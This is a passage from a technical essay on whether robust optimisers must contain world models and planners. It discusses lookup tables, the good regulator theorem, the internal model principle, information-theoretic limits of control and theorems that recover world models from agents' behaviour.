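Σ 2^(−lᵢ) ≤ 1,

where lᵢ is the length of the code for string i. The table's total length, Σ nᵢlᵢ, is smallest when lᵢ = log₂(m/nᵢ), so that common strings get short codes. This gives the lower bound

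L = Σ nᵢ log₂(m/nᵢ) = m H(P),

where P is the distribution that gives string i a probability of nᵢ/m. The instructions for searching the table and decoding its entries take up further space.

For example, a table with four inputs and four different outputs has eight distinct entries, each needing 3 bits, so it takes at least 24 bits. If all four inputs have the same output, that output appears four times and its code needs only 1 bit, which reduces the total to 16 bits. Harwood therefore advises anyone trying to rule out a table to choose inputs that should produce many different outputs.

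In his main example, the box appears to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string, and its program is a million bits long. If every input and output is different, the bound is m log₂ m, which reaches a million when m is about 63,000. After about 31,500 correct answers, we know that the program isn't a lookup table, though it might still give a wrong answer for a string we haven't tried.

The figure depends on Harwood's definition. A numbered list of answers needn't store the inputs, because each answer's position identifies its input. Ruling out such a list would take about twice as many tests.

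Readers of the post were more concerned about programs that are partly tables. One asked about a program that first computes something simple, such as the remainder when a number is divided by N, and then looks up the answer. Harwood's example is a program that squares the last digit of a whole number. It can calculate the last digit and then look up the square in a table with ten rows, and it will be right for infinitely many inputs. He counts this as really computing the function, because the first step captures something important about it. When another reader suggested counting only the distinct outputs, Harwood agreed that this was the right limit for anyone who wanted to rule out tables anywhere in a program. His example has at most ten distinct outputs, so a program that computes it could always contain a small table.

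The reader who had asked about remainders also described a program that uses neither a table nor a direct calculation. It can check an answer but not work one out, so it tries every possible answer in turn. A more sceptical reader held that calculating a function is just a very good way of compressing its table, and that which algorithm a program uses nearly always matters more than whether it uses a table. Harwood replied that the difference shows up on new inputs, since any finite table leaves some inputs out. Language models can't be plain tables because they accept far more sentences than they could store. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences just ten items long.

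Garrabrant replied that a giant table isn't directly a counterexample, because the only way to produce one that behaves like an agent may be to have an agent search for it. A large one almost certainly won't arise by luck. If each row has two possible actions and only one is right, the chance that a billion random rows are all right is 1 in 2^1,000,000,000, so something has to supply a billion bits of selection.

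Whatever fills in the table need not be a planner. The tabular learner described earlier fills in its table by trying actions and recording the results. But it has to encounter a situation before it can fill in that row, which limits it to situations that come up often. Chess players have much larger tables, which list the best result obtainable from every position with up to seven pieces, more than 400 trillion in all. Computers filled these in by working backwards from every possible checkmate under the exact rules of the game. A program that consults such a table can play these endings perfectly without looking ahead, because another program has already worked out the results.

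Garrabrant's reply works for tables like these. It defends the longer version of his claim, which allows the agent to be in the table's history, but not the claim that the planner must be inside the system now.

We can exclude lookup tables by limiting length or by adding environments they don't list, but many of the remaining systems still aren't planners. *When does external behaviour imply internal structure* compares a table with a reflex agent, which applies rules to its latest observation, and a model-based agent, which keeps a running record of its environment. Asking the last two to repeat the previous number separates them, because the reflex agent has no memory and fails. The difference is harder to detect in richer tasks. When a program wins at the racing game Mario Kart, we can't easily tell whether it kept track of the other drivers and planned ahead or just reacted well.

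Altair observes that if a good lookup table has a shorter equivalent, the shorter policy gets its structure from how the table was compressed. That policy doesn't have to be a planner. The wall follower, for example, has only eight rows but is equivalent to an enormous table listing every history in every loop-free maze. *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* places language models somewhere between plain lookup tables and planners, as large collections of short circuits that can be combined. A limit on length therefore rules out enormous lookup tables, but not compact policies that don't plan.

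### Verdicts

The table shows whether each case is a counterexample to the claim that *every* robustly steering system contains a world model and a planning process. None of the cases refutes Kwa's version, which allows exceptions as long as they become rare.

| Case | Small target? | Robust? | Reaches far? | World model or search inside? | Earlier planning? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
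| Black hole | Depends how we count | Only close to the hole | Weakly | No | No | Excluded by robustness |
| Nuclear bomb | Depends how we count | Yes, by force | Yes | No | Yes | Refutes the universal claim if we count coarsely, unless actions must fit the situation |
| Pathogen that doesn't evolve | Yes | Not against vaccines | Yes | No | Only if designed | Excluded by robustness |
| Automated computer attack | Yes | Until somebody repairs the flaw | Yes | No | Yes | Excluded by robustness; planning moved elsewhere |
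| Thermostat | Yes | Against ordinary weather | Disputed | No | Yes | Excluded by robustness |
| Wall follower | Yes | In all loop-free mazes | Within the maze | No | Yes, in finding the rule | Refutes the universal claim for those mazes |
| Natural selection | Unclear | Against slow changes | Yes | Disputed | No | Unresolved |
| Robot fleet with daily selection | Yes | Yes, given time | Yes | Search, but no clear model | In part | Unresolved |
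| Mixed gradient algorithm | Same as the original planner's | As robust as the original | As far as the original | Both, but not as separate parts | Not needed | Refutes only the demand for separate parts |
| Lookup table | Yes | Only for listed histories | Yes | No | Usually | Refutes the universal claim; planning usually moved elsewhere |

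## How much information a controller must have about its environment

A bomb can flatten a town without any information about it, but a thermostat has to respond to the temperature of the room. Several theorems concern how much information a system needs about its surroundings to steer them as well as it does. A proof that every successful system contains a world model would establish part of the claim that optimisation implies internal planning.

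### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System", a paper in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. People still repeat its title as a slogan. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth writes that the paper's title and summary may be the most misleading he has ever seen on a mathematics paper.

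In the theorem, a system is in some state S, a regulator takes an action R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. A good regulator minimises the entropy of Z. Suppose half of all days are warm and half are cold. A heating controller always leaves the room at 20°C on warm days, but on cold days it leaves it at 20°C or 21°C with equal probability. The final temperature has an entropy of 0.81 bits, which the controller could reduce to zero by always choosing 20°C. The same reasoning shows that an optimal regulator never produces two different outcomes from the same state. If several actions would lead to the same outcome, choosing among them at random adds needless complexity, so the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in a given state.

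Conant and Ashby count such a regulator as a model because R is then a function of S. This is a very weak sense of "model". A regulator that copied S would qualify, and so would one that did the same thing in every state, since a constant is also a function. The proof also assumes that the regulator observes S directly, so it doesn't have to infer S. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the theorem excludes good regulators that are needlessly complex.

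Wentworth first lets the regulator see only some evidence about S, and has it maximise expected utility. If two pieces of evidence imply the same probabilities for S, the same action is best in both cases. The simplest optimal regulator therefore behaves as if it had worked out those probabilities and chosen its action from them alone, though it need not actually do this. Wentworth was unsure whether the result also held for a regulator that minimises entropy, and *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) proved a version for that case.

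To show that a regulator must really contain a model, Wentworth adds a bottleneck. Imagine a driver who hears a long traffic report at breakfast and learns only at noon where he has to go. He can't hear the report again, so he has to rely on what he remembers. If his destination is always the airport, he only needs to remember the best route there. If it could be anywhere in the city, he needs to remember the condition of every road that might matter. The theorem has four conditions:

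- The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
- It receives some information early and has to keep it until later.
- It keeps as little information as it can while still deciding optimally.
- Whenever two early messages imply different probabilities for S, at least one of the tasks that might come later has a different best response to each.

Under these conditions, the information the regulator keeps must correspond exactly to the probabilities of the possible states. If a bridge is 60% likely to be open after one report and 90% likely after another, the regulator must distinguish the two reports, because the best route to some destination would differ. It must also discard details that don't affect the probabilities, such as the announcer's jokes, because they never change the best route.

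The theorem establishes something about what a system stores, but only under demanding conditions. Few systems make perfect decisions with the smallest possible memory, and the set-up assumes that all the early information passes through one place. The stored probabilities also describe only the current state of the world, and the theorem doesn't establish how the driver gets from them to a route. He might plan one or look it up in an enormous table with a row for every combination of traffic and destination.

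### The internal model principle

The internal model principle, from control engineering, is related to the slogan but more rigorous. According to the principle, a controller that perfectly cancels a certain class of disturbances must, under suitable assumptions, contain a copy of the process that generates them. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) describes the principle as precise and falsifiable within its scope.

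Cruise control is a simple example. Suppose a long, steady hill would slow a car by 6 km/h, and the controller adds enough power to recover 2 km/h for every 1 km/h of error. The car settles 2 km/h below the set speed, because an error of 2 produces a correction of 4, and 6 − 4 = 2. A better controller keeps a running total of the error and sets the power in proportion to that total. The total grows until the error is zero, then stays constant and keeps the power at the right level. This works because the disturbance is constant and the running total can stay constant when the error is zero. To cancel a steady hum, a controller would need a component that can keep oscillating at the same frequency by itself.

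The controller needs the copy because its error signal is zero under perfect regulation. It must keep producing the right correction without that signal, so it has to generate the correction internally.

Dovetail's page *Our Writings* quotes a common version of the internal model principle, that a feedback regulator must incorporate a dynamic model of its environment, and calls it a sentence "where every word needs a footnote". In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) give several assumptions behind one general version. The environment that causes the disturbances must run by itself, unaffected by the controller. The controller must see the full state of the thing it regulates. The system must eventually reach the target states from any starting point and stay in them. They find another of the standard assumptions "rather difficult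 to motivate".

They also show that we can interpret the resulting model as a set of beliefs about the environment. These beliefs change over time to keep up with the environment, but the controller's observations don't affect how they change, much as someone can follow the tides with a printed table and a watch without looking at the sea. The model doesn't include the effects of the controller's actions, because the environment is assumed not to respond to them, so it isn't the kind of world model a planner needs.

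Virgo and colleagues avoid most of these assumptions by changing what counts as having a model. They were partly responding to researchers in artificial life, who have built many simulated creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model. Virgo and colleagues let an observer pick a set of good states, such as those in which a room is between 19°C and 25°C. The agent is a good regulator if it and its environment together can start somewhere in that set and never leave it. They prove that an observer can then always interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment, which the agent updates consistently as sensor readings come in.

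The theorem is very general, and it covers the creatures without models because the beliefs it attributes may be trivial. An observer who chose a different set of good states might also attribute different beliefs to the same machine. So the theorem gives a way to describe every good regulator, but it doesn't identify anything inside one that a bad regulator would lack.

### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

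Another approach is to ask how many bits of information a controller must use. Earplugs block noise quite well without using any information about it, since they do the same thing whatever the sound. Noise-cancelling headphones pick up the incoming sound with a microphone and play an inverted copy that cancels it, so their output carries a great deal of information about the noise. They can remove sounds that get past earplugs, and can also let voices through.

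Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, prove a general limit on this advantage, which they had first published in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. Let X be the initial state of the environment, A the controller's action and Y the final state. Let B be the largest reduction in entropy that any blind policy can achieve from any distribution of initial states. Then

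H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A).

Each bit by which a controller beats B therefore requires at least one bit of mutual information between its actions and the initial state.

The proof is short. Take all the occasions on which the controller chooses one particular action, a. On those occasions the initial states have some distribution of their own, and the result is the same as if a blind controller that always chose a had met that distribution. The entropy can therefore fall by at most B:

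H(Y|A=a) ≥ H(X|A=a) − B.

Averaging over all the actions gives H(Y|A) ≥ H(X|A) − B. Knowing the action can't make Y more uncertain on average, so H(Y) is at least H(Y|A). Putting these together,

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ H(X) − H(X|A) + B = I(X;A) + B.

Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example is equivalent to a switch that is on or off with equal probability, which a controller can either flip or leave alone. A blind controller can't reduce the switch's entropy, so B is zero. A controller that sees the switch can make sure it always ends up off, which removes 1 bit of entropy using 1 bit of information. If its sensor is wrong 10% of the time, both figures fall to 0.53 bits, so the controller still removes as much entropy as the limit allows.

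A controller can also waste information. Touchette and Lloyd consider one that measures how far something is from its target and moves it back by the measured amount. If the measurement errors are as large as the typical distance, the controller has half a bit of information but doesn't reduce entropy, because it replaces the original error with an equally large measurement error. Moving the object back by only half the measured distance would reduce entropy by half a bit.

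### A guessing game with five bits

The following game shows how to use the theorem. A computer secretly picks a string of five zeros and ones, with all 32 strings equally likely, and a player enters a string of her own. If she matches the computer's string, the output is 00000. Otherwise the output is the computer's string. She tries to make the entropy of the output as low as possible.

A player who sees nothing can lower the entropy slightly, from 5 bits to 4.94, by always entering 11111, because the output is then 00000 for two of the computer's 32 strings. A player who sees the first few digits can copy them and enter ones for the rest. The last column of the table shows how much information we could infer from the reduction in entropy alone.

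| Digits seen | Entropy of output (bits) | Reduction (bits) | Information we can infer (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

To fill in that column we need B. A blind player who always enters 11111 merges two of the computer's strings, 11111 and 00000, into one output and leaves the others as they are. This removes only the uncertainty about which of the two the computer picked, which is 1 bit if it always picks one of them with equal probability, and less for any other distribution. Guessing at random doesn't help, so B is 1 bit. A perfect player removes 5 bits and must therefore have at least 4 bits of information. She actually needs about 4.8 bits, because only one guess works for each string except 00000, for which any guess will do.

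The theorem gives a poor estimate for the player who sees four digits. She has 4 bits of information, but we can infer only 1.17. We can infer 3 bits if we change the test so that the computer picks only strings that end in 1, because she then always guesses correctly and removes all 4 bits of entropy. We need to see only the computer's strings and the outputs, not her guesses.

B has to be calculated from the most favourable starting distribution, rather than the one the player actually faced, because the theorem would otherwise be false. Suppose a wrong guess now makes the computer output one of the 31 strings other than 00000 at random, and that the computer still picks only strings ending in 1. The player who sees four digits removes 4 bits of entropy using 4 bits of information. A blind player increases the entropy by at least 0.95 bits. With that as the baseline, the formula would limit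 the sighted player to removing 4 − 0.95 = 3.05 bits, but she removes 4.

With this baseline, however, the theorem gives little or no information about the controller when a blind action can remove a lot of entropy. The bomb that flattens all 20 buildings whatever their initial pattern removes 20 bits blindly, so B is 20 and we can't infer anything about how anyone aimed it.

### What a password can unlock

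In the game, seeing the fifth digit removes the last 2.83 bits of entropy, while seeing the first removes less than a tenth of a bit. Wentworth had conjectured that, under a different measure of optimisation, observing n bits could never add more than n bits of optimisation.

In his set-up, the system receives a random goal, observes something about its environment, and then acts. The number of bits of optimisation is the mutual information between the goal and the outcome, which is roughly how much choice the system has over what happens. In a small example, the outcome is 0 if the action matches a hidden random bit and 1 if it doesn't. The system can't influence the odds without seeing the bit, but if it sees the bit, it can produce whichever outcome its goal requires. Observing one bit therefore gives the system one bit of optimisation, which is consistent with the conjecture.

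The conjecture is false. Wentworth found a counterexample after a commenter, Yair Halberstadt, had suggested several that nearly worked. In it, a channel can carry a million-bit message but is guarded by a random 50-bit password. A sender submits her message along with a guess at the password, and the channel outputs 0 unless the guess is right, in which case the message goes through. Without the password, she has about one chance in 10¹⁵ of guessing it, so on average she transmits around a billionth of a bit. With the password, she transmits about a million bits, so 50 bits of observation can add about a million bits of optimisation.

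The password example doesn't contradict the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, which is about reducing the outcome's entropy, or making it more predictable. A sender without the password already makes the outcome almost perfectly predictable, since it is nearly always 0. Knowing the password lets her choose among an enormous number of outcomes, but that extra choice doesn't reduce entropy. If her goal varies, it makes the outcome less predictable.

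A version of the conjecture does hold for a single fixed goal. Compare the controller with an imaginary one that takes each action equally often but chooses without regard to the state of the environment. The KL divergence between the two joint distributions of state and action is exactly I(X;A), by the definition of mutual information. The outcome depends on the state and action in the same way in both cases, and KL divergence can't grow as effects pass from one layer to the next. So if Y is the real controller's outcome and Y′ the imaginary one's,

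D(Y‖Y′) ≤ I(X;A).

If the sender has one particular message in mind, the real controller always succeeds and the imaginary one succeeds once in 2⁵⁰ attempts. The divergence is 50 bits, which is also her score by Yudkowsky's measure with the imaginary controller as the baseline. She therefore gained as many bits as she observed. The extra choice of messages came from the channel, which could already carry a million bits once someone got past the lock.

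One reader thought the password was a kind of cheat, because the world as a whole doesn't work like a lock. One reply was that a little knowledge often has enormous effects. For example, knowing which catalyst to use in the Haber process takes very few bits and lets people make vast amounts of fertiliser and explosives. The response was that this is knowledge of the laws of nature, whereas the conjecture was about knowledge of the current state of the world. The distinction matters because the mutual information in all these theorems is between actions and the initial state, so it doesn't count what the controller knows about how the world works.

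### Aiming for a particular outcome

Reducing entropy is only part of optimisation, since a system can make the world very predictable and also very bad. However, the theorem becomes useless if the fall in entropy is replaced with a gain in expected utility to account for this. Expected utility is an average over combinations of initial state and action, so it can't exceed the utility of the best single combination. If the blind baseline can use any starting distribution, it can always start in the best initial state and take the best action for it, and no controller can do better, however much it knows. In the password example, the password would always be the one the blind sender was going to guess.

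In 2026 a research fellow at Dovetail proved a theorem for a controller that aims at a goal distribution G over outcomes. G can put all its probability on one outcome, but it doesn't have to. Good poker players, for example, have to vary what they do with the same hand, because opponents can exploit somebody who always folds it. The loss L of a policy is the KL divergence from G to the outcomes that the policy produces, averaged over initial states:

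L = Σ P(x) D(G‖P(Y|x)).

A policy that matches the goal exactly in every state has zero loss. If L₀ is the lowest loss that a blind policy can achieve, then

I(X;A) ≥ L₀ − L − c√L,

where c depends only on the probabilities of the initial states. A controller that gets much closer to the goal than any blind one must therefore have information about its environment. The baseline L₀ uses the same initial distribution that the controller faces, which is what the Touchette–Lloyd theorem couldn't allow, and a simple iterative method can calculate it. The theorem also has a more general form, in which the baseline policies see part of the available information instead of none.

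The fellow illustrates the theorem with an example about the weather. It rains half the time, and the task is to go out with an umbrella if it is raining and without one if it is dry. Staying at home always fails the task. Without information about the weather, the best policy is to go out and toss a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, which gives a loss of 1 bit. If we observe a policy that succeeds 99% of the time in both kinds of weather, its loss is only 0.0145 bits, and by the theorem it must have information about the weather.

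In this example, the Touchette–Lloyd theorem does not show that the policy needs any information. The policy reduces 1 bit of uncertainty about the weather to 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether the task succeeds, a reduction of 0.92 bits. But always staying at home makes failure certain, which is a reduction of 1 bit without any information. The new theorem avoids this problem because certain failure has an infinite loss.

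The example also shows why the inequality needs a correction term. L₀ − L is 0.986 bits, but a direct calculation shows that a policy can succeed 99% of the time with only 0.92 bits of information. Without the term c√L, the inequality would overstate how much information the policy needs. The term is zero when the policy always reaches the goal.

Another of the fellow's examples is a computer service that can fail in six ways, with five possible repairs, each of which fixes only some of the faults. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that the six faults are equally likely. Four of the repairs fix one fault each and the fifth fixes the other two. An operator who restores the service every time has zero loss, so she must have at least L₀ bits of information. The best blind policy chooses the fifth repair a third of the time and each of the others a sixth of the time. Its loss is

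L₀ = ⅔ log₂ 6 + ⅓ log₂ 3 = 2.25 bits.

Her choice of repair carries exactly this much information about the fault, but from the Touchette–Lloyd theorem we could infer only about a tenth of it. The operator turns 2.58 bits of uncertainty about the fault into certainty that the service is running. But if the fault is always one of five, a blind operator who always picks a repair that fixes none of them turns 2.32 bits of uncertainty into certainty that the service is down. We could infer only the difference, 0.26 bits.

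### Information without a model or a plan

A system that uses a world model to deal with changing situations must act differently in different situations, so its actions must share information with the situation. In that sense, mutual information between situations and actions is necessary for a working world model. Someone who always starts from the same house could plan a perfect route that shares no information with her starting point, but only because her starting point never varies.

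Having information about the environment doesn't guarantee that a controller will succeed. In the guessing game, a player who sees all five digits and enters the opposite of each one has 5 bits of information but never matches the computer's string, so she does worse than the blind player. A controller can also use information successfully without a model. The headphones invert the microphone signal, which a very simple circuit can do. The friend who drives to the airport from any of four houses shares 2 bits of information with his starting point, and so does a driver who just reads the correct turns off a card.

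A controller can use a large amount of information without much memory. Touchette and Lloyd extend their theorem to repeated actions by counting, at each step, only the information that is new given what the controller has already done. A thermostat that decides once a minute whether to heat can use up to 1,440 bits in a day, but it never needs to store more than one bit at a time.

These theorems are more useful for ruling out explanations of a controller's success than for identifying how it works. If a controller beats the blind baseline by 4 bits, at least 4 bits of information about the environment must have reached its actions, so an explanation that relies on luck or brute force is wrong. But the controller could still be a planner, a reflex or a lookup table, since each can have the same 4 bits.

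Testing whether a system knows how the world works requires a further step. The Dovetail fellow suggests watching a system that reliably solves Rubik's Cubes, then preventing it from turning one face clockwise. Three anticlockwise turns have the same effect, so a solver that understands the cube should need at most three times as many moves. If it gets stuck, it had probably learned habits that depended on the missing move.

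*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) measures this kind of knowledge. It considers an environment with n states and m actions, and treats every possible set of rules for moving between states as equally likely beforehand. Seeing a deterministic policy that is optimal for some non-constant reward then provides n log₂ m bits of information about the rules. With ten states and four actions, that is 20 bits, exactly the space needed to store the policy as a table with one action for each state. The policy can therefore carry all of this information without containing a separate model of the rules.

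## Recovering a world model from a capable agent's behaviour

A driver can respond to the state of the roads without knowing where each turning leads, but needs that knowledge to plan a new route. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent must know, in some form, what its actions lead to if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals. Their proof is a procedure for working out the rules of the agent's environment from its choices.

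### Goals that work as bets

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A world model here means an estimate of every transition probability, with limited error. Someone with accurate estimates could simulate the environment and plan in it.

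The agent is a deterministic policy that takes in a goal and the history so far and returns an action. The simplest goals are to take a certain action or reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. These can be combined in sequence, and the number of simple goals in the longest sequence is the overall goal's depth, n. A goal can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. The better option depends on how likely each is to work, so the robot's choice gives information about those probabilities.

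For any goal of depth n or less, the agent can fall short of the best possible agent by an amount limited by its failure rate, δ. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

The procedure estimates one probability at a time. Suppose a lever opens a gate 70% of the time. An observer who doesn't know this tells the agent to pull the lever ten times and offers it two ways to succeed. If the agent steps left first, it succeeds when the gate opens at most k times. If it steps right first, it succeeds when the gate opens more than k times. After that first step, the agent can't improve its chance of success.

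When k is 6, the chance of at most six openings is 35%, so the best agent steps right. When k is 7, the chance of at most seven is 62%, so it steps left. The observer sees the switch at 7 and estimates the probability as 7/10. An agent with δ = 0.5 could make either choice when k is 6 or 7, but must choose as the best agent does when k is 5 or 8. Its switch must therefore come at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate lies between 0.6 and 0.8.

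Each attempt adds two steps to the goal (pulling the lever and getting the outcome) and the opening move adds one, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. In general, the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose a lever works half the time and an agent has a failure rate of 0.1 on goals of depth 101 (50 attempts). The error in the estimated probability is then at most √(0.5/90), or about 0.075. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 gives the same maximum error on goals of depth 901.

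The agent doesn't need to know much about rare events. If a lever works once in a hundred pulls on average, the best bet is that it won't work at all in 50 pulls. That is also the best bet for a lever that never works, so the observer would estimate both probabilities as zero.

The theorem assumes competence at every goal of depth n, but the proof uses only one goal for each value of k. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 probabilities to estimate. With 50 attempts, an observer could find each switching point in about six questions by halving the range of k each time, for a total of about 12,000 questions.

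### Immediate goals, and a test on imperfect agents

The result depends on goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve at the next step, its choices don't narrow down any of the probabilities. To light a lamp immediately, for example, the agent only has to know which of two buttons is more likely to work. If it presses the red one, we learn that red is at least as likely to work as blue. Both might always work, or neither might ever work, so we can't rule out any value for either button's probability. Goals that involve repeated attempts reveal more because the agent's choices then depend on how often a single action works.

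The researchers tested a simplified version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount. For goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error fell from 0.066 to 0.031 as the goal depth rose from 10 to 600.

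Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them, which makes the low average errors encouraging. Each agent built an explicit model from its experience and planned with it. The procedure had no access to that model, so recovering it was a real test of the procedure. However, the experiment doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model would acquire one.

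### What an optimal policy for one reward reveals

Many agents pursue a single objective and can't take instructions, so an observer can't offer them bets. Harwood and colleagues need only a policy that is optimal for one reward, which carries n log₂ m bits about an environment with n states and m actions. For 100 states and 4 actions, that is 200 bits. The number is the same for any reward that differs between at least two states, whether the agent maximises a discounted total, a long-run average or the total over a fixed number of steps. (If the total covers only one step, every state must be a possible starting point.)

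The proof relies on symmetry. There are mⁿ policies that pick one action for each state. Suppose two of them differ only in one state, where one presses a red button and the other a blue one. If the two buttons swap effects in that state, the blue policy does exactly as well as the red one did before. The swap therefore turns every environment in which the red policy is best into one in which the blue policy is best. It is also reversible and preserves volume in the space of possible environments, so the two policies are best in equal shares of that space. The same argument works for any pair of policies.

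Ties don't affect the count, because two policies do exactly equally well only in a set of environments with zero volume. Each policy is therefore the single best one in 1/mⁿ of the space. Learning which policy is best narrows the possible environments to that fraction, which gives n log₂ m bits of information. With two states and two actions, for example, each of the four policies is best in a quarter of the environments, so we learn 2 bits.

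The result holds for any starting beliefs that would stay the same if somebody relabelled the actions, not just the belief that all environments are equally likely. An observer who already knows that the "left" button usually moves things left will generally learn less.

These 200 bits give only a small part of the information in the environment's rules. An environment with 100 states and 4 actions has 39,600 independent transition probabilities, so the policy supplies about one bit for every 198 of them. The policy shows which action is best in each state but not how likely any outcome is. A planner given a new goal in the same environment would need to know much more.

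The 200 bits also depend on knowing that the policy is optimal. Such a policy, like a good lookup table, almost certainly won't arise by luck, but the agent need not have helped select it. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form of any internal model. Their theorem covers only deterministic, memoryless policies that are exactly optimal in fully observed environments, and they leave nearly optimal policies for future work.

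### Random choices and hidden states

Agents often choose partly at random, and most can't see everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the procedure to both cases. An agent that chooses partly at random must have a failure rate below one half. An agent that picks its side of every bet by tossing a coin always does at least half as well as the best agent, but its choices reveal nothing. The observer looks for the value of k at which the agent starts to favour the other side. The guarantee is weaker than for a deterministic agent. For the lever that works half the time, with 50 attempts and a failure rate of 0.1, the largest possible error rises from 0.075 to about 0.12.

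The theorem also holds when states are hidden, even if they all look the same to the agent. For example, a blindfolded agent in the room with the lever can choose its first step and then wander at random, pulling whatever it finds. Since there is no time limit, it will eventually have pulled the lever ten times. It may never find out that it has succeeded, but it is as likely to win the bet as an agent that can see.

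This works because the observer defines the goals in terms of the environment's true states. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, a blindfolded agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the environment, and the theorem would fail. The paper suggests that it might also fail if agents were penalised for taking too long.

The paper also simplifies the goals so that each offers only two sequences of outcomes, whereas a bet on at most seven openings in ten covers a great many. For example, suppose a lever works 20% of the time. The best agent would rather bet on seven failures in a row (21%) than on one success (20%), but would choose one success over eight failures in a row (17%). An observer can work out from these two choices alone that the probability is between about 19% and 20%. The error for these goals shrinks roughly in proportion to log n/n, faster than the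 1/√n of the original bound.

In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav consider environments with hidden states ("POMDPs") that an observer can restart. The observer can then put the agent through the same history repeatedly and question it each time. They show that an agent optimal for a rich enough set of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations. The resets can be approximate, which adds a small error but greatly reduces the number of trials.

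### What memory has to keep apart

Nayebi assumes a low average failure rate over a set of tests, instead of a low failure rate on every goal. The proofs again use bets, and rely on the fact that backing the wrong side lowers the success rate more when the odds are lopsided. Suppose an agent falls at most 5% short of the best possible success rate on a bet. If one side has a 70% chance of winning, the agent can back the other side at most 8.75% of the time. If the better side has only a 51% chance, the agent could back the wrong side every time and still fall less than 4% short. Good average performance therefore requires an agent to get most of the clear-cut predictions right, but not the close ones.

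Nayebi approximately recovers the transition probabilities from both random and deterministic policies when the agent sees the full state. When some of the state is hidden, the tests concern future observations, such as whether a light will come on after a certain series of actions. The probabilities then can't be recovered from simple bets, even if the agent is perfect. Someone who always bets on the more likely outcome will bet on rain whether its chance is 60% or 90%. Nayebi constructs pairs of environments that have different probabilities but the same best bet on every test.

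The remedy is to let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds. The agent faces this choice with ten lotteries, whose odds are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. If it always chooses correctly, the observer can estimate the event's probability with a typical error of at most 5 percentage points. If its choices fall 1% short of the best on average, the maximum typical error rises to 15 points.

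A model of this kind predicts what would happen if the agent took a given action, but not what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose two buttons each light a lamp half the time. One hidden coin toss might decide the result for both buttons, or each button might have its own toss. Each button's chance of lighting the lamp is the same either way, but if one fails, we can be sure the other would have failed too only if they share a toss. A planner doesn't need this knowledge, because it only has to predict the results of actions it might still take.

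Nayebi also proves that an agent must remember some of what it has observed to perform well on certain tasks. For example, a driver might reach identical junctions on two drives, after passing a different sign on each. One sign means that the bridge ahead is 90% likely to be open, and the other means that it is only 10% likely. If her memory is in the same state after both drives, she will bet the same way on the bridge each time and fall at least 44% short of the best possible on average. If she does better than that, she must have remembered something about the sign.

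Engineers often give an agent a belief state, which lists the probability of each hidden state given everything the agent has seen. Nayebi's theorem shows that good decisions require some of the distinctions in a belief state, because the agent's memory has to separate any two histories that call for confident and opposite predictions. The agent doesn't have to store probabilities to do this, since a complete record of what it has seen would also separate the histories.

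Nayebi's modularity theorem applies when the tests fall into separate groups, such as questions about traffic and questions about weather. The agent's memory must then keep the distinctions that matter for each group, a property Nayebi calls "informational modularity". Despite the name, the theorem doesn't require separate components for traffic and weather, because a single memory that mixes the two kinds of information satisfies it as long as it preserves both. A similar result covers conditions that change which answer is right. If the best bet at a junction is different at rush hour, memory must record whether it is rush hour.

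Another result is that if two agents both do almost perfectly on the same tests and remember only the distinctions those tests require, their memories must match, apart from how each labels its states. This would help anyone who hopes to find the same concepts in different networks, but real networks may store a great deal that the tests don't need. All these conclusions depend on the tests, since an agent need not remember a sign that never affects any of its bets.

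### Agents that are competent only in places

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a uniform failure rate is an unrealistic assumption, because real agents are usually good at some things and bad at others. If an agent does 90% as well as the best agent on some goal, it does only 48% as well when the observer asks it to achieve that goal seven times in a row, returning to the start each time. The observer can push the failure rate as close to 1 as she likes by adding repetitions. The proof covers policies that choose actions based on the current state and the goal, and assumes that such a policy handles each repetition as it handles the goal by itself.

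This is consistent with the original theorem, which fixes the depth. But failure rates tend to rise with depth, which makes it less plausible that very deep goals can make up for a high failure rate.

Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time. They test the agent on goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition, and prove that if its failure rate on them is below one half,

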